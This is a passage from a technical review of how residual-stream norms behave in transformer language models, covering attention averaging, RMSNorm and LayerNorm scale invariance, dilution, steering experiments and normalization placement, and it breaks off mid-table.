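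The attention output is the average of $e^{s_n}v_n$ over the tokens divided by the average of $e^{s_n}$, where $s_n$ is the score and $v_n$ the value. If the tokens are independent, both averages converge to constants as the number of tokens grows, so their ratio does too. This argument doesn't need the assumption about the average value. It is also safer than the paper's proof, which keeps only the pairs of values with the same sign and then treats their products as if they averaged zero.

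The result has two limitations. It shows that differences in the output between texts shrink, so the output approaches a constant vector, but that vector need not be short. It also holds only in the limit of large $N$, and $N$ may have to be very large before the effect appears. If the scores lie between $-5$ and $5$, a single weight can be as large as about $22{,}000/N$, so a head could in principle still concentrate on one token in a text of thousands.

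The paper acknowledges that real text breaks the assumptions, since words depend on the words before them and nothing forces the average value to be zero. It therefore measures the decay in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, using one coordinate of the attention output and 100 sequences at each length. For random tokens without positional encoding, the standard deviation falls roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, the same rate as in Chi and colleagues' formula, so quadrupling the length roughly halves it. The decline is still clear with positional encoding restored and with real sentences, though it no longer has to follow that rate. The paper presents this as a finding about current frontier models, but one coordinate in the first layer of a one-billion-parameter model is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

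Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B. They used random tokens, including at the first position, because BOS would have had no variance there. In layer 1, the standard deviation of the averaged values, taken over all coordinates, drops sharply after the first position. The drop remains after the output matrix, so it reaches the residual stream. They argue that this contrast also starts the first-token outlier. When they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became an attention sink too.

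These results concern the attention write, but the norm is that of the whole residual stream. A shrinking write matters most in the early layers, where the stream has a small norm. Xiang found that the root mean square after the first attention block of Qwen2.5-0.5B can be as low as 0.012. At three quarters of the network's depth, the stream contains dozens of writes, many of them from MLPs, so the nearly flat norms that Aparin and Gaintseva measured there over generated tokens are compatible with strong averaging in the first layer.

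### What could make the norm grow

In Wang and colleagues' formula, $\beta$ can't be negative because a correlation can't exceed 1. With random weights, the expected norm therefore either falls with position or stays level. Any growth would have to come from training or from the text.

Values may become more correlated later in a text. The average of $m$ values with correlation $\rho$ has variance $v\,(\rho + (1-\rho)/m)$, so the part that the values share doesn't average out. If $\rho$ were 0.1 at position 100 and 0.4 at position 1,000, the attention output would nearly double in length, even though it averages ten times as many tokens. Correlation might rise like this in a text that keeps returning to the same subject, but none of these studies measured how it changes with position.

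Attention can also become sharper. A head that spreads its weight equally over 100 tokens has $\sum w_j^2 = 0.01$. If, at a later position, it puts half its weight on one highly relevant token, the sum rises to at least 0.25 and the norm of the output becomes about five times as large. Such a match is more likely in a longer text, for example because a name or phrase recurs. But a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens, which can draw weight away from the match, so the net effect on the norm could be an increase or a decrease.

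Changes in how much attention goes to the first token would have a similar effect. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* cites a finding that the BOS token's value vector in GPT-2 Medium is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Attention to BOS therefore adds almost nothing to a head's output. If a head's weight on BOS fell from 90% early in a text to 80% later, its output would become about twice as long, provided that the average of the other values stayed the same length.

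A positional offset could raise the norm directly. If the text-dependent part has norm 10, and an offset at right angles to it grows from norm 0 to norm 10, the total norm rises from 10 to 14.1. An offset of norm 1 would raise it only to 10.05, so a positional signal can be easy to detect and still hardly change the norm.

RoPE models can produce such an offset without adding a position vector. The BOS token's value vector is the same in every text, so if the attention it receives depends on position, attention heads add a vector to the residual stream with a fixed direction and a size that depends on position. Ruscio and colleagues found evidence of this kind of signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the heads that attend most to the first token wrote vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.66 across prompts, versus 0.14 for the heads that attend to it least. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the BOS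 embedding removed 40% of the positional effect carried by the residual stream at the first few positions. They didn't measure how much this signal changes the norm.

Finally, when a block adds a write $a$ to the stream $x$, the new norm depends on the write's direction as well as its length:

$$\lVert x+a\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2 + 2\,x\cdot a$$

The last term averages zero with random weights, but not necessarily in a trained model. If the stream has norm 10 and the write has norm 3, the result has norm 10.4 when they are at right angles, 11.8 when their cosine is 0.5 and 8.9 when it is $-0.5$. The norm could grow with position even while attention writes shrink, if writes at later positions align more closely with the stream. Recording the length of each write and its cosine with the stream at each position would distinguish this from the other explanations.

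### Drafters, which carry their state forward

The norm does grow from token to token in a different kind of transformer, the EAGLE-3 drafter, which Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) studied in *Attention Drift*. A drafter is a small model that speeds up a large language model through speculative decoding: it proposes several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. An EAGLE-3 drafter consists of one pre-norm transformer layer. At the first step, it starts from internal vectors of the large model. At later steps, it starts from its own previous output, carried over along an unnormalized residual path.

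They measured the root mean square of the drafter's output over 80 multi-turn prompts:

| Large model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 8 | Step 8 ÷ step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.92 | 4.87 | 5.86 | 14.02 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 3.47 | 4.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 1.7 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 87 | 89 | 95 | 138 | 1.6 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 497 | 511 | 537 | 647 | 1.3 |

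The growth averages about 4% to 20% per step. Eldenk and colleagues interpret it as growth with depth. Each step adds another layer's output to the same vector, so eight steps resemble eight extra layers on top of the large model, even though each step also moves forward by one token.

Two experiments support this view. In the first, a drafter for Llama 3.1 8B normalized the vector it passed on, and its root mean square stayed flat, at 1.21 in the first step and 1.20 in the eighth. In the second, pre-norm and post-norm drafters were trained on chains of only two steps and then run for longer. The pre-norm drafter's root mean square rose from 9.76 to 44.52 by step 8, and by step 16 the large model accepted none of its proposals. The post-norm drafter's root mean square stayed near 1.2 to 1.3, and its acceptance rate at step 16 was 53%.

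Attention sinks don't explain the growth. A drafter with a gate inside its attention block gave almost no attention to the first token, but its root mean square still rose from 8.41 to 39.07. Rescaling the vector at every step in a trained pre-norm drafter doesn't solve the problem either. When Eldenk and colleagues tried this, the average number of accepted tokens fell from 3.06 to 1.33, so the drafter had come to depend on the changing scale.

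## Working out what normalization hides and what it passes on

Eldenk and colleagues' drafter had come to depend on the scale of a vector, even though its blocks receive that vector only in normalized form. The same can happen in any pre-norm model, because normalization removes the scale from a block's input, but the block adds its output to the unnormalized stream, where the scale still matters.

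### Scale invariance and epsilon

Let $m = \frac1d\sum_j x_j^2$ be the mean square of a vector's coordinates. For any positive constant $c$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(cx)_k = g_k\,\frac{c\,x_k}{\sqrt{\epsilon + c^2 m}} = g_k\,\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\epsilon/c^2 + m}}$$

If $\epsilon$ were zero, $c$ would cancel, and $cx$ would have exactly the same normalized read as $x$. The proof for LayerNorm is the same, with $x_k-\mu$ in place of $x_k$ and $\sigma^2$ in place of $m$, because multiplying $x$ by $c$ multiplies both its mean and its standard deviation by $c$. The gain and bias are applied after normalization, so they don't affect this result.

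Attention computes its queries, keys and values from normalized vectors, so multiplying each position's residual stream by a different positive constant doesn't change them or the block's output. If the raw norm rose steadily through a text and nothing else changed, the next attention block would produce the same output.

Multiplying the vector by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c^2$, so $\epsilon$ matters more for shorter vectors. Before the gain is applied, the normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{m/(m+\epsilon)}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, this is 0.5% short of $\sqrt d$ when the root mean square of the input is about 0.03, and 29% short when it is about 0.003. Most residual streams have a root mean square far above this range. Of the seven models that Gupta and colleagues measured, Llama-3-8B had the shortest vectors relative to its width. Its average norm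 of 12.1 corresponds to a root mean square of 0.19 and a shortfall of about 0.014%.

In the first few layers, $\epsilon$ can keep normalization from fully removing the stream's scale. Xiang found a root mean square of 0.012 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. At that size, an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ would make the normalized vector 3.3% too short, and doubling the stream would reduce the shortfall to 0.9%. With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-7}$, close to the default of PyTorch's RMSNorm, the shortfall would be under 0.05% either way.

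### Doubling a state and adding an offset

Suppose a feature, such as whether the text is in French, has a direction in the residual stream. At some position, the stream has a component of 3 along that direction and a remainder of 4 at right angles to it, so its norm is 5. A probe that uses the feature's direction as its weight vector measures a raw projection of 3. After normalization, the feature has size $3/5 = 0.6$. The actual normalization also multiplies by $\sqrt d$ and applies the gain, but these factors are the same for every token, so the example leaves them out.

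Now change the state in two ways: double everything, or add an offset of 12 at right angles to both components.

| State | Feature | Remainder | Offset | Raw norm | Raw projection | Normalized read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Doubled | 6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Offset added | 3 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 3/13 ≈ 0.23 |

If the probe classifies a text as French when the raw projection exceeds 4.5, only the doubling changes the classification. If a neuron in the next MLP activates when the feature's normalized projection exceeds 0.4, only the offset turns the neuron off.

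The offset dilutes the feature: it makes the whole vector longer, so normalization divides the feature by a larger number. An offset of norm $o$ at right angles to a state of norm $r$ multiplies every other component of the read by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+o^2/r^2}}$$

An offset a tenth as long as the state reduces the read by only 0.5%, one half as long reduces it by 11%, and one of equal length reduces it by 29%. A positional offset therefore has to be comparable to the rest of the stream before dilution matters much. The first-token outlier is an extreme case, in which a few huge coordinates dilute everything else in the vector.

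Real offsets are rarely exactly orthogonal to a feature. If the offset of 12 has a cosine of 0.1 with the feature's direction, it raises the raw projection from 3 to 4.2. The norm becomes 13.3, so the normalized projection falls from 0.6 to 0.32. A researcher who looked only at the raw projection would conclude that the feature had become 40% stronger, although the next block receives it at about half its former strength.

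Dilution can have a large effect on attention because attention weights depend exponentially on scores. Suppose a head's score for a token is ten times the feature's normalized read. The original state then gets a score of 6, and the state with the offset gets 2.3. Before softmax scales the weights to sum to one, the token with the original state has about 40 times the weight of the token with the offset.

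The gain can't undo this dilution. A small gain on the offset's coordinates would remove the offset from the read but leave the feature at 3/13. A larger gain on the feature's coordinates could compensate for a constant offset, but not for one that grows along the text. Normalization discards only the overall length and preserves the ratios 3:4:12, so an MLP could in principle estimate the dilution from the offset's share of the read and adjust its response.

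Researchers often treat the normalization's divisor as a fixed number for each token, which ignores dilution. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. They removed each attention head's write from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalization, and recorded how much the score of the correct next token changed. An estimate that kept the old divisor was wrong by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model with constant divisors, so the original model's error came entirely from changes in the divisor.

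### Offsets along the all-ones direction

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it computes the standard deviation, so it removes any offset along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. RMSNorm keeps the offset, which can then increase the RMS and shrink the rest of the vector.

A four-coordinate example shows the difference. Let the feature lie along $(1,-1,0,0)$ and the remainder along $(0,0,1,-1)$. With components of 3 and 4 along these directions, the state is $(2.12, -2.12, 2.83, -2.83)$. An offset of norm 12 along the all-ones direction adds 6 to each coordinate, which gives $(8.12, 3.88, 8.83, 3.17)$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 6 and recovers the original state, so the feature's read is 0.6 again. RMSNorm rescales the full vector, whose norm is 13, so the read is 3/13.

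The difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm seems to matter little in trained models, at least those released up to 2024. Even in GPT-2 XL, the exception among the models that Gupta and colleagues measured, removing the component along the all-ones direction shortens the average vector by only about 2%. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm and so doesn't remove this component, the angle to the all-ones direction averaged 90.01 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For random vectors of the same width, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 degrees, so Llama's vectors have even less of this component than random ones. At two standard deviations from the average, it accounts for about 0.003% of the squared length. These figures pool all positions and layers, so a few unusual tokens could still differ, but they make a large all-ones offset unlikely at ordinary positions.

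Newer evidence does show a difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm models, but its cause is unclear. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, which proposes scoring SAE latents by cosine, Naihin and Stambler (2026) removed individual directions from the residual stream and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then compared how well a token's cosine with the direction and its raw projection predicted the size of the change. In the deep layers of RMSNorm models, the cosine was the better predictor for roughly 70% to 90% of directions. In three LayerNorm models, this share fell from about 90% in shallow layers to between 40% and 57% in deep ones.

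Naihin and Stambler suggest that the mean of the coordinates carries information about the norm into LayerNorm blocks. This is hard to accept, since LayerNorm subtracts that mean and is as insensitive to scale as RMSNorm. One of the three models was Pythia-6.9B, where Gupta and colleagues found an average angle within a degree of 90. Naihin and Stambler have not tested their explanation directly and call the question open. The comparison also depends on the choice of tokens. Among tokens with similar norms in Qwen3-8B, the cosine was the better predictor for only 40% to 70% of directions.

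### How scale returns at the next addition

In the original state, the stream has norm 5. If a block adds a write of norm 1 at right angles to it, the stream turns by $\arctan(1/5) = 11.3$ degrees. In the doubled state, the block receives the same normalized input and produces the same write, but the stream has norm 10 and turns by only 5.7 degrees. The next block reads the direction of the sum, so the doubling does change its input. Scaled to unit length, the sum has a component along the write of $1/\sqrt{26} = 0.20$ in the original state and $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.10$ in the doubled state.

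One line of algebra makes this general. If the stream is $cx$ and the block writes $a$, then

$$cx + a = c\left(x + \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

If the stream $x$ is scaled by a positive factor $c$ and a block then writes $a$, the result is $cx + a = c(x + a/c)$. The next normalization removes the outer $c$, so the next block receives the same input as if the stream were still $x$ and the write had been $a/c$. The same holds at every later addition. Doubling the stream at one point therefore has the same effect on everything downstream as halving all later writes at that position, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

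Small differences in how far each write turns the stream can add up. If 25 later blocks each wrote a vector of norm 1, all at right angles to the stream and to each other, the original state, with norm 5, would turn by 45 degrees and the doubled one by 27. Doubling the stream just before the final normalization would leave the prediction unchanged, because nothing is added after that point. Doubling the embedding and every write would also leave it unchanged. A change in norm along a text affects the model's computation when later writes don't grow by the same factor.

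The effect is easiest to see when a block has to erase a feature. Suppose the block writes $-3$ along the feature's direction, turning the state $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. In the doubled state the write is still $-3$, so $(6, 8)$ becomes $(3, 8)$ and the next block still reads the feature at 0.35. With the offset of 12, erasure fails because the write is too small. If the write is proportional to the read, a read of 0.23 instead of 0.6 produces a write of only $-1.15$, and 1.85 of the feature survives. This difficulty underlies Heimersheim and Turner's explanation for growth over layers.

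#### The size of real writes

The effect of a change in scale therefore depends on how large the writes are relative to the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this ratio in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems. The stream's norm grew rapidly with depth, and the writes grew more slowly. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Csordás et al. point to weight decay as a likely reason late writes don't keep up, since it discourages the larger weights that late layers would need.

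They also measured the cosine between each write and the stream. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half had negative cosines, which they interpret as erasing features. In the second half the cosines were positive, which suggests that these layers strengthen features already in the stream. Incomplete erasure is therefore a more realistic concern in the first half. A write that points along the stream changes the stream's length but barely changes its direction.

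A change of scale early in the network should matter more than the same change later, because more writes follow it and those writes are larger relative to the stream. Late changes should also affect other tokens less. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the network for the earlier part of a text, the computations at later positions hardly changed, except for some layers near the top.

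Their ratios are averages over tokens, so they don't show whether writes grow as fast as the stream at later positions. To check this, one can divide the norm of each write by the norm of the incoming stream at every position. If the raw norm doubles between positions 100 and 1,000 and the ratio stays constant, the doubling has little effect on the model. If the ratio halves, the later blocks have half the influence on the stream's direction at position 1,000.

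#### The gradient bound

The same division affects training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove a limit on the gradient that passes backward through RMSNorm. If $y$ is the normalized read of $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\max_k |g_k|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\;\lVert\nabla_y \mathcal{L}\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\epsilon + \tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}$$

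The bound follows from the derivative of RMSNorm, which is

$$J = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{d\,\mathrm{rms}(x)^2}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets never lengthens a vector, so the gain and the root mean square set the limit on the gradient. The matrix reduces the component along $x$ to a fraction $\epsilon/\mathrm{rms}(x)^2$ of its size, which is the scale invariance described earlier, expressed as a derivative. It leaves vectors perpendicular to $x$ unchanged, so a small write in such a direction changes the read in proportion to $1/\mathrm{rms}(x)$. Doubling the stream halves the limit on the gradient and also halves this change in the read, just as it roughly halved the turn from 11.3 to 5.7 degrees.

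In models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained, longer vectors coincided with larger reductions in the gradient. But this reduction affects only the gradient that passes through the normalization. The residual connection carries the rest past the block unchanged, and in most layers the total gradient at each token hardly changed across the attention block.

Like McClendon and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations grow during training because long vectors weaken the gradients that collect at attention sinks. When Chen and colleagues weakened those gradients in another way during training, the attention sinks remained but the massive activations became much smaller. Raw norms can therefore affect what a model learns, even though normalization removes them from each block's input.

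### Swapping directions and swapping norms

Naihin and Stambler tested directly how much Qwen3-8B's predictions depend on the norm and the direction of its residual vectors. At each of three layers, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and split each token's residual vector into its norm and its direction. They then replaced either the norm or the direction of one token's vector with the other's and let the model continue. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

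Swapping directions produced 219 times as much KL divergence as swapping norms in the headline result, and between 87 and 2,560 times as much across the three layers. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend mainly on direction, but the ratio needs careful interpretation because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance when disturbances are small. A divergence 219 times as large therefore corresponds to a disturbance about 15 times as large.

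The two swaps also differ in how much they change the vector. Two random tokens usually have similar norms but quite different directions, so a direction swap usually replaces nearly everything the vector represents. A typical norm swap changes the length by only about 10% if norms in Qwen3-8B vary as little as those that Aparin and Gaintseva measured for last prompt tokens and generated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B.

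In their second experiment, Naihin and Stambler changed a token's norm by more, multiplying it by factors from 0.5 to 5, and compared the effect with that of a random direction at the original norm. The random direction now caused only 2.2 times as much KL divergence at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. They also mention a ratio of about 10 for swaps at layer 18, which they don't reconcile with the much larger figures they give elsewhere. Direction has the larger effect in every version, but how much larger depends heavily on the design of the test.

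In both experiments, the ratio rises with depth. Naihin and Stambler explain this in one place by saying that RMSNorm progressively erases magnitude, and in another by saying that fewer layers remain in which magnitude can influence direction. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better. Each normalization completely removes the scale from the copy passed to one block but leaves the stream itself unchanged, so magnitude is not progressively erased. The scale has its effect through later additions to the stream, and few of these remain after a deep layer.

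### Scaling the norm during steering

Steering experiments by Aparin and Gaintseva seem to support the opposite conclusion. In the seven models whose norms they had measured, they turned the residual stream toward the direction for a concept, such as positive sentiment, until its cosine with that direction reached a chosen target. They then multiplied the stream's norm by a factor from 0.9 to 1.2. They did this at every position, three quarters of the way through the network. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

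| Target cosine | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1.0 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Factor that restores the original content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 1.40 |

At the strongest setting, a 20% larger norm cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and it was the best of the four factors in all 70 test runs. It hardly changed the steering itself, since success on the target tasks varied by at most 2.5 percentage points between the factors. But perplexity was still 84 times the normal level, so the model remained badly damaged, and at the weakest setting the larger norm was slightly harmful.

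Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm determines how much information a token's vector can hold, so a longer vector can hold both the concept and everything else. Scale invariance makes this unlikely as it stands. The next block normalizes its input, so it receives the same vector for all four factors and gets no more information from a longer one. The benefit has to come from later additions to the residual stream.

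The last column of the table, which isn't from their paper, suggests how. If the state with components 3 and 4 is steered toward a concept at right angles to both, with the norm held at 5 and a target cosine of 0.7, the component along the concept is 3.5 and the original components shrink to 2.14 and 2.86. Later writes don't shrink to match, so they are too large relative to the original content. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 brings the original components back to 2.57 and 3.43, and a factor of 1.4 would restore them to 3 and 4. When the state starts at right angles to the concept, the factor that restores them is $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the target cosine.

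The factors with the lowest perplexity roughly follow this column. The best factor is at or below 1.0 for the weakest setting and rises to 1.2, the largest tested, for the two strongest. Another of Aparin and Gaintseva's comparisons is consistent with this explanation. At high strengths, steering by simple addition, which leaves the original components at 3 and 4 and lets the norm grow, damaged perplexity much less than norm-preserving steering to the same cosine. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. One test would be to try factors above 1.4 and check whether perplexity at the strongest setting starts to rise again.

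These results are consistent with the swap experiment. Even under strong steering, direction matters far more than norm. Turning the stream to a cosine of 0.7 multiplied perplexity by 152, and then changing the norm by 20% altered the result by a factor of 1.8. The swap experiment compares changes in direction with changes in norm, mostly for ordinary differences in norm, while the steering experiment makes an extreme change in direction, then holds the direction fixed and varies only the norm. In both cases, the norm doesn't affect what the next block reads, but it has a smaller effect once later blocks add their writes.

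### Replacing per-token scaling with a constant

Baroni and colleagues modified GPT-2 models so that blocks divide by the average standard deviation over all tokens at that point in the network, instead of each token's own standard deviation. The rest of LayerNorm stays the same. In the example, with a fixed divisor of 5, doubling the state raises the feature's reading from 0.6 to 1.2, and adding the offset of 12 leaves it at 0.6. The modified blocks therefore respond to the same changes as a raw probe.

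Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced the LayerNorms one at a time, with some fine-tuning on web text after each replacement. They first replaced those before the MLPs, then those before attention, and finally the one before the prediction. The process took from 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small to 800 for GPT-2 XL.

Fine-tuning on web text improves a model's predictions of similar text, so the fairest comparison is with a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The table gives the average loss per token on held-out web text and on a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied collection.

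| Model | Web text: original | LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm replaced | Filtered Pile: original | LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

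On web text, replacing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067, which corresponds to a 1.5% to 7% increase in perplexity. The increase is small, but further fine-tuning didn't eliminate it.

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL failed badly on a very small number of sequences in the unfiltered Pile. These raised its average loss to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The filter had removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text, such as control characters. A plausible explanation is that these tokens produced unusually long vectors, which LayerNorm would have scaled down but a fixed divisor would have left disproportionately long.

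Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That is reasonable for GPT-2 after retraining, but it doesn't mean that the original models ignore differences in scale. Removing all the LayerNorms at once failed, which suggests that the trained weights depend on them. Retraining also mostly removed the large differences in norm between positions, as the smaller first-token norms show, rather than making the models able to handle them. An early version of the method without the penalty on uneven scale worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

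The modified models also lost a mechanism that appears to depend on dilution. GPT-2 Medium's last MLP contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. But a large write, like the offset of 12, makes the stream longer, so the final normalization shrinks everything else, including the differences between scores, and the prediction becomes less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each of the top three neurons' activations with its average, the original model's loss increased, while the loss of the model without LayerNorm didn't change.

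The modified model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how uncertain they are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this drop, because attention and MLP blocks now also have to handle inputs of varying size.

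## Checking where the model places its normalization layers

The calculations for the doubled state and the offset assume a pre-norm model, in which normalization affects only the copy that each block reads. Other placements change what a raw norm means. In a post-norm model, for example, a doubled state can't stay doubled after the next addition, because the model normalizes the stream itself.

### Finding the placement

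Let $M$ be an attention or MLP block and $N$ a normalization. Three arrangements are common:

| Placement | Stream after the block | Normalizations per layer | Normalization before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x + M(N(x))$ | 2 | Yes |
| Post-norm | $N(x + M(x))$ | 2 | Not needed |
| Peri-norm | $x + N_2(M(N_1(x)))$ | 4 | Yes |

Pre-norm and post-norm models have the same number of normalizations per layer, so telling them apart requires checking whether the code adds the block's output to the residual stream before or after normalizing.

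A good technical report gives the equation that shows where the normalization layers go. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for peri-norm, which it calls "sandwich norm". It also gives the initial gains: 1 for each input normalization and $1/\sqrt L$ for each output normalization, where $L$ is the number of layers. With that output gain, each write to the residual stream has a length of about $\sqrt{d/L}$ at the start of training, where $d$ is the width of the stream. $L$ writes at right angles to each other therefore add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt d$, regardless of the model's depth. The gains are learned, so this may not hold after training.

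Architecture and layer names are less reliable than equations for determining where a model normalizes. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's uneven norms to its "post-norm architecture", but Gemma 2 is a peri-norm model in this report's terms. In Hugging Face's code, the layer called `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the MLP's input in Llama but the attention block's output in Gemma 2. Gemma 2 also stores its gains differently. As *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes, it multiplies by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the stored parameter, so a stored value of zero means a gain of one.

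A few models, such as OLMo 2, normalize only the output of each block, computing $x + N(M(x))$. Their blocks receive the residual stream without normalization, so they lack the scale invariance of a pre-norm block.

Running the model can confirm the placement. Multiplying the stream by ten just before a block should leave the block's write unchanged in a pre-norm or peri-norm model, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Dividing each coordinate of the write by the output gain distinguishes these two. If the model is peri-norm and uses RMSNorm, the result has a root mean square of almost exactly 1 at every token.

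### One large write in three models

Suppose the stream has 100 coordinates and a norm of 10, all gains are one, and a block produces an output of norm 1,000 at right angles to the stream. The next block writes a vector of norm 10 at right angles to both the stream and that output.

| Placement | Norm added | Norm of the stream afterwards | Original content in the next block's input | Turn caused by the next write |
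|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6° |
| Post-norm | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 45° |
| Peri-norm | 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 35° |

Post-norm removes the large norm, but the original content still reaches the next block at a hundredth of its former size, as it does under pre-norm. A later block could recover the content by writing a vector that cancels the large one. This vector would need a norm of 1,000 under pre-norm or 10 under post-norm, and in either case a 1% error would leave a remnant as large as the content. Peri-norm limits this dilution because it shrinks the output before it is added to the residual stream.

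*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows the pre-norm case in Llama 2 7B. Before the block that produces the massive activations, the vectors of the affected tokens differ. After it, their cosine similarities approach 1 because a few huge coordinates dominate all of them. Normalization keeps the size of the next block's input moderate, but that input is nearly the same vector for every affected token.

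### Why bounded writes don't make Gemma 2's stream uniform

Output normalization limits how fast the stream can grow with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, for a given input, the average size of the stream's coordinates grows at most linearly with depth under peri-norm, and that no such limit exists under pre-norm. The growth is at most linear because normalization caps the length of each write, so 100 writes can add at most 100 times that length. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that the stream's variance grows exponentially during training in pre-norm models, while post-norm keeps it roughly constant but can weaken the gradients in deep models.

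Residual-stream norms can differ widely between tokens even when their growth is limited. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and therefore 84 writes to the stream. If the stream starts with norm 10 and each write also has norm 10, the final norm is 92 when all the vectors are at right angles and 850 when they all point the same way. Two tokens that receive writes of the same norm could therefore end up with norms that differ by a factor of nine.

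The writes needn't have equal norms either, because the layer applies the gain after the division. With 100 coordinates, a write concentrated on one coordinate with a gain of 5 has norm 50, while a write spread over coordinates with a gain of 1 has norm 10.

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that raw activation norms can vary by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and recording sites. Part of that range may come from the choice of sites, because they recorded attention outputs before the output normalization and MLP outputs after it. They compared layers and sites, not tokens. The evidence on tokens comes from Aparin and Gaintseva, who found that Gemma's norms varied more between texts than those of Llama and Qwen.

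Output normalization enlarges weak outputs as well as shrinking strong ones, which matters when comparing positions. In Chi and colleagues' random pre-norm model, the attention write at position 512 had 1/512 of the variance of the write at position 1. With output normalization, both writes would have nearly the same length. Measuring only the writes in a peri-norm model can therefore miss the shrinkage of attention outputs, so it is worth recording the outputs before normalization too.

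Trained models seem to rely on these layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that the stream collapsed without the output normalizations in its Gemma experiments. Deleting them from a peri-norm model therefore doesn't show how it would behave under pre-norm.

### Why the output layer puts little pressure on the norm

In pre-norm and peri-norm models, the gradient passing back through the final normalization has almost no component along the final state, because of the scale invariance described earlier. The prediction loss therefore provides almost no direct signal about whether the final state's norm should be 10 or 10,000. Earlier states get an indirect signal, because their norm determines how much later writes change the residual stream's direction, but this signal also weakens as the norm grows.

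Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, tested this in looped language models, which apply the same stack of layers several times. Like Eldenk and colleagues' drafter, a looped model feeds its output back into itself. Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text, using four loops and no normalization between loops. They varied whether the readout, which turns the final state into a prediction, used RMSNorm or the raw state. They also varied whether the training loss came from the last loop only or from the predictions after every loop.

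The table gives the norm of the final state in the 44M model over 20,480 held-out tokens, for one training run of each kind.

| Loss | Readout | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | RMSNorm | 5,644 | 5,493 | 8,768 | 11,798 |
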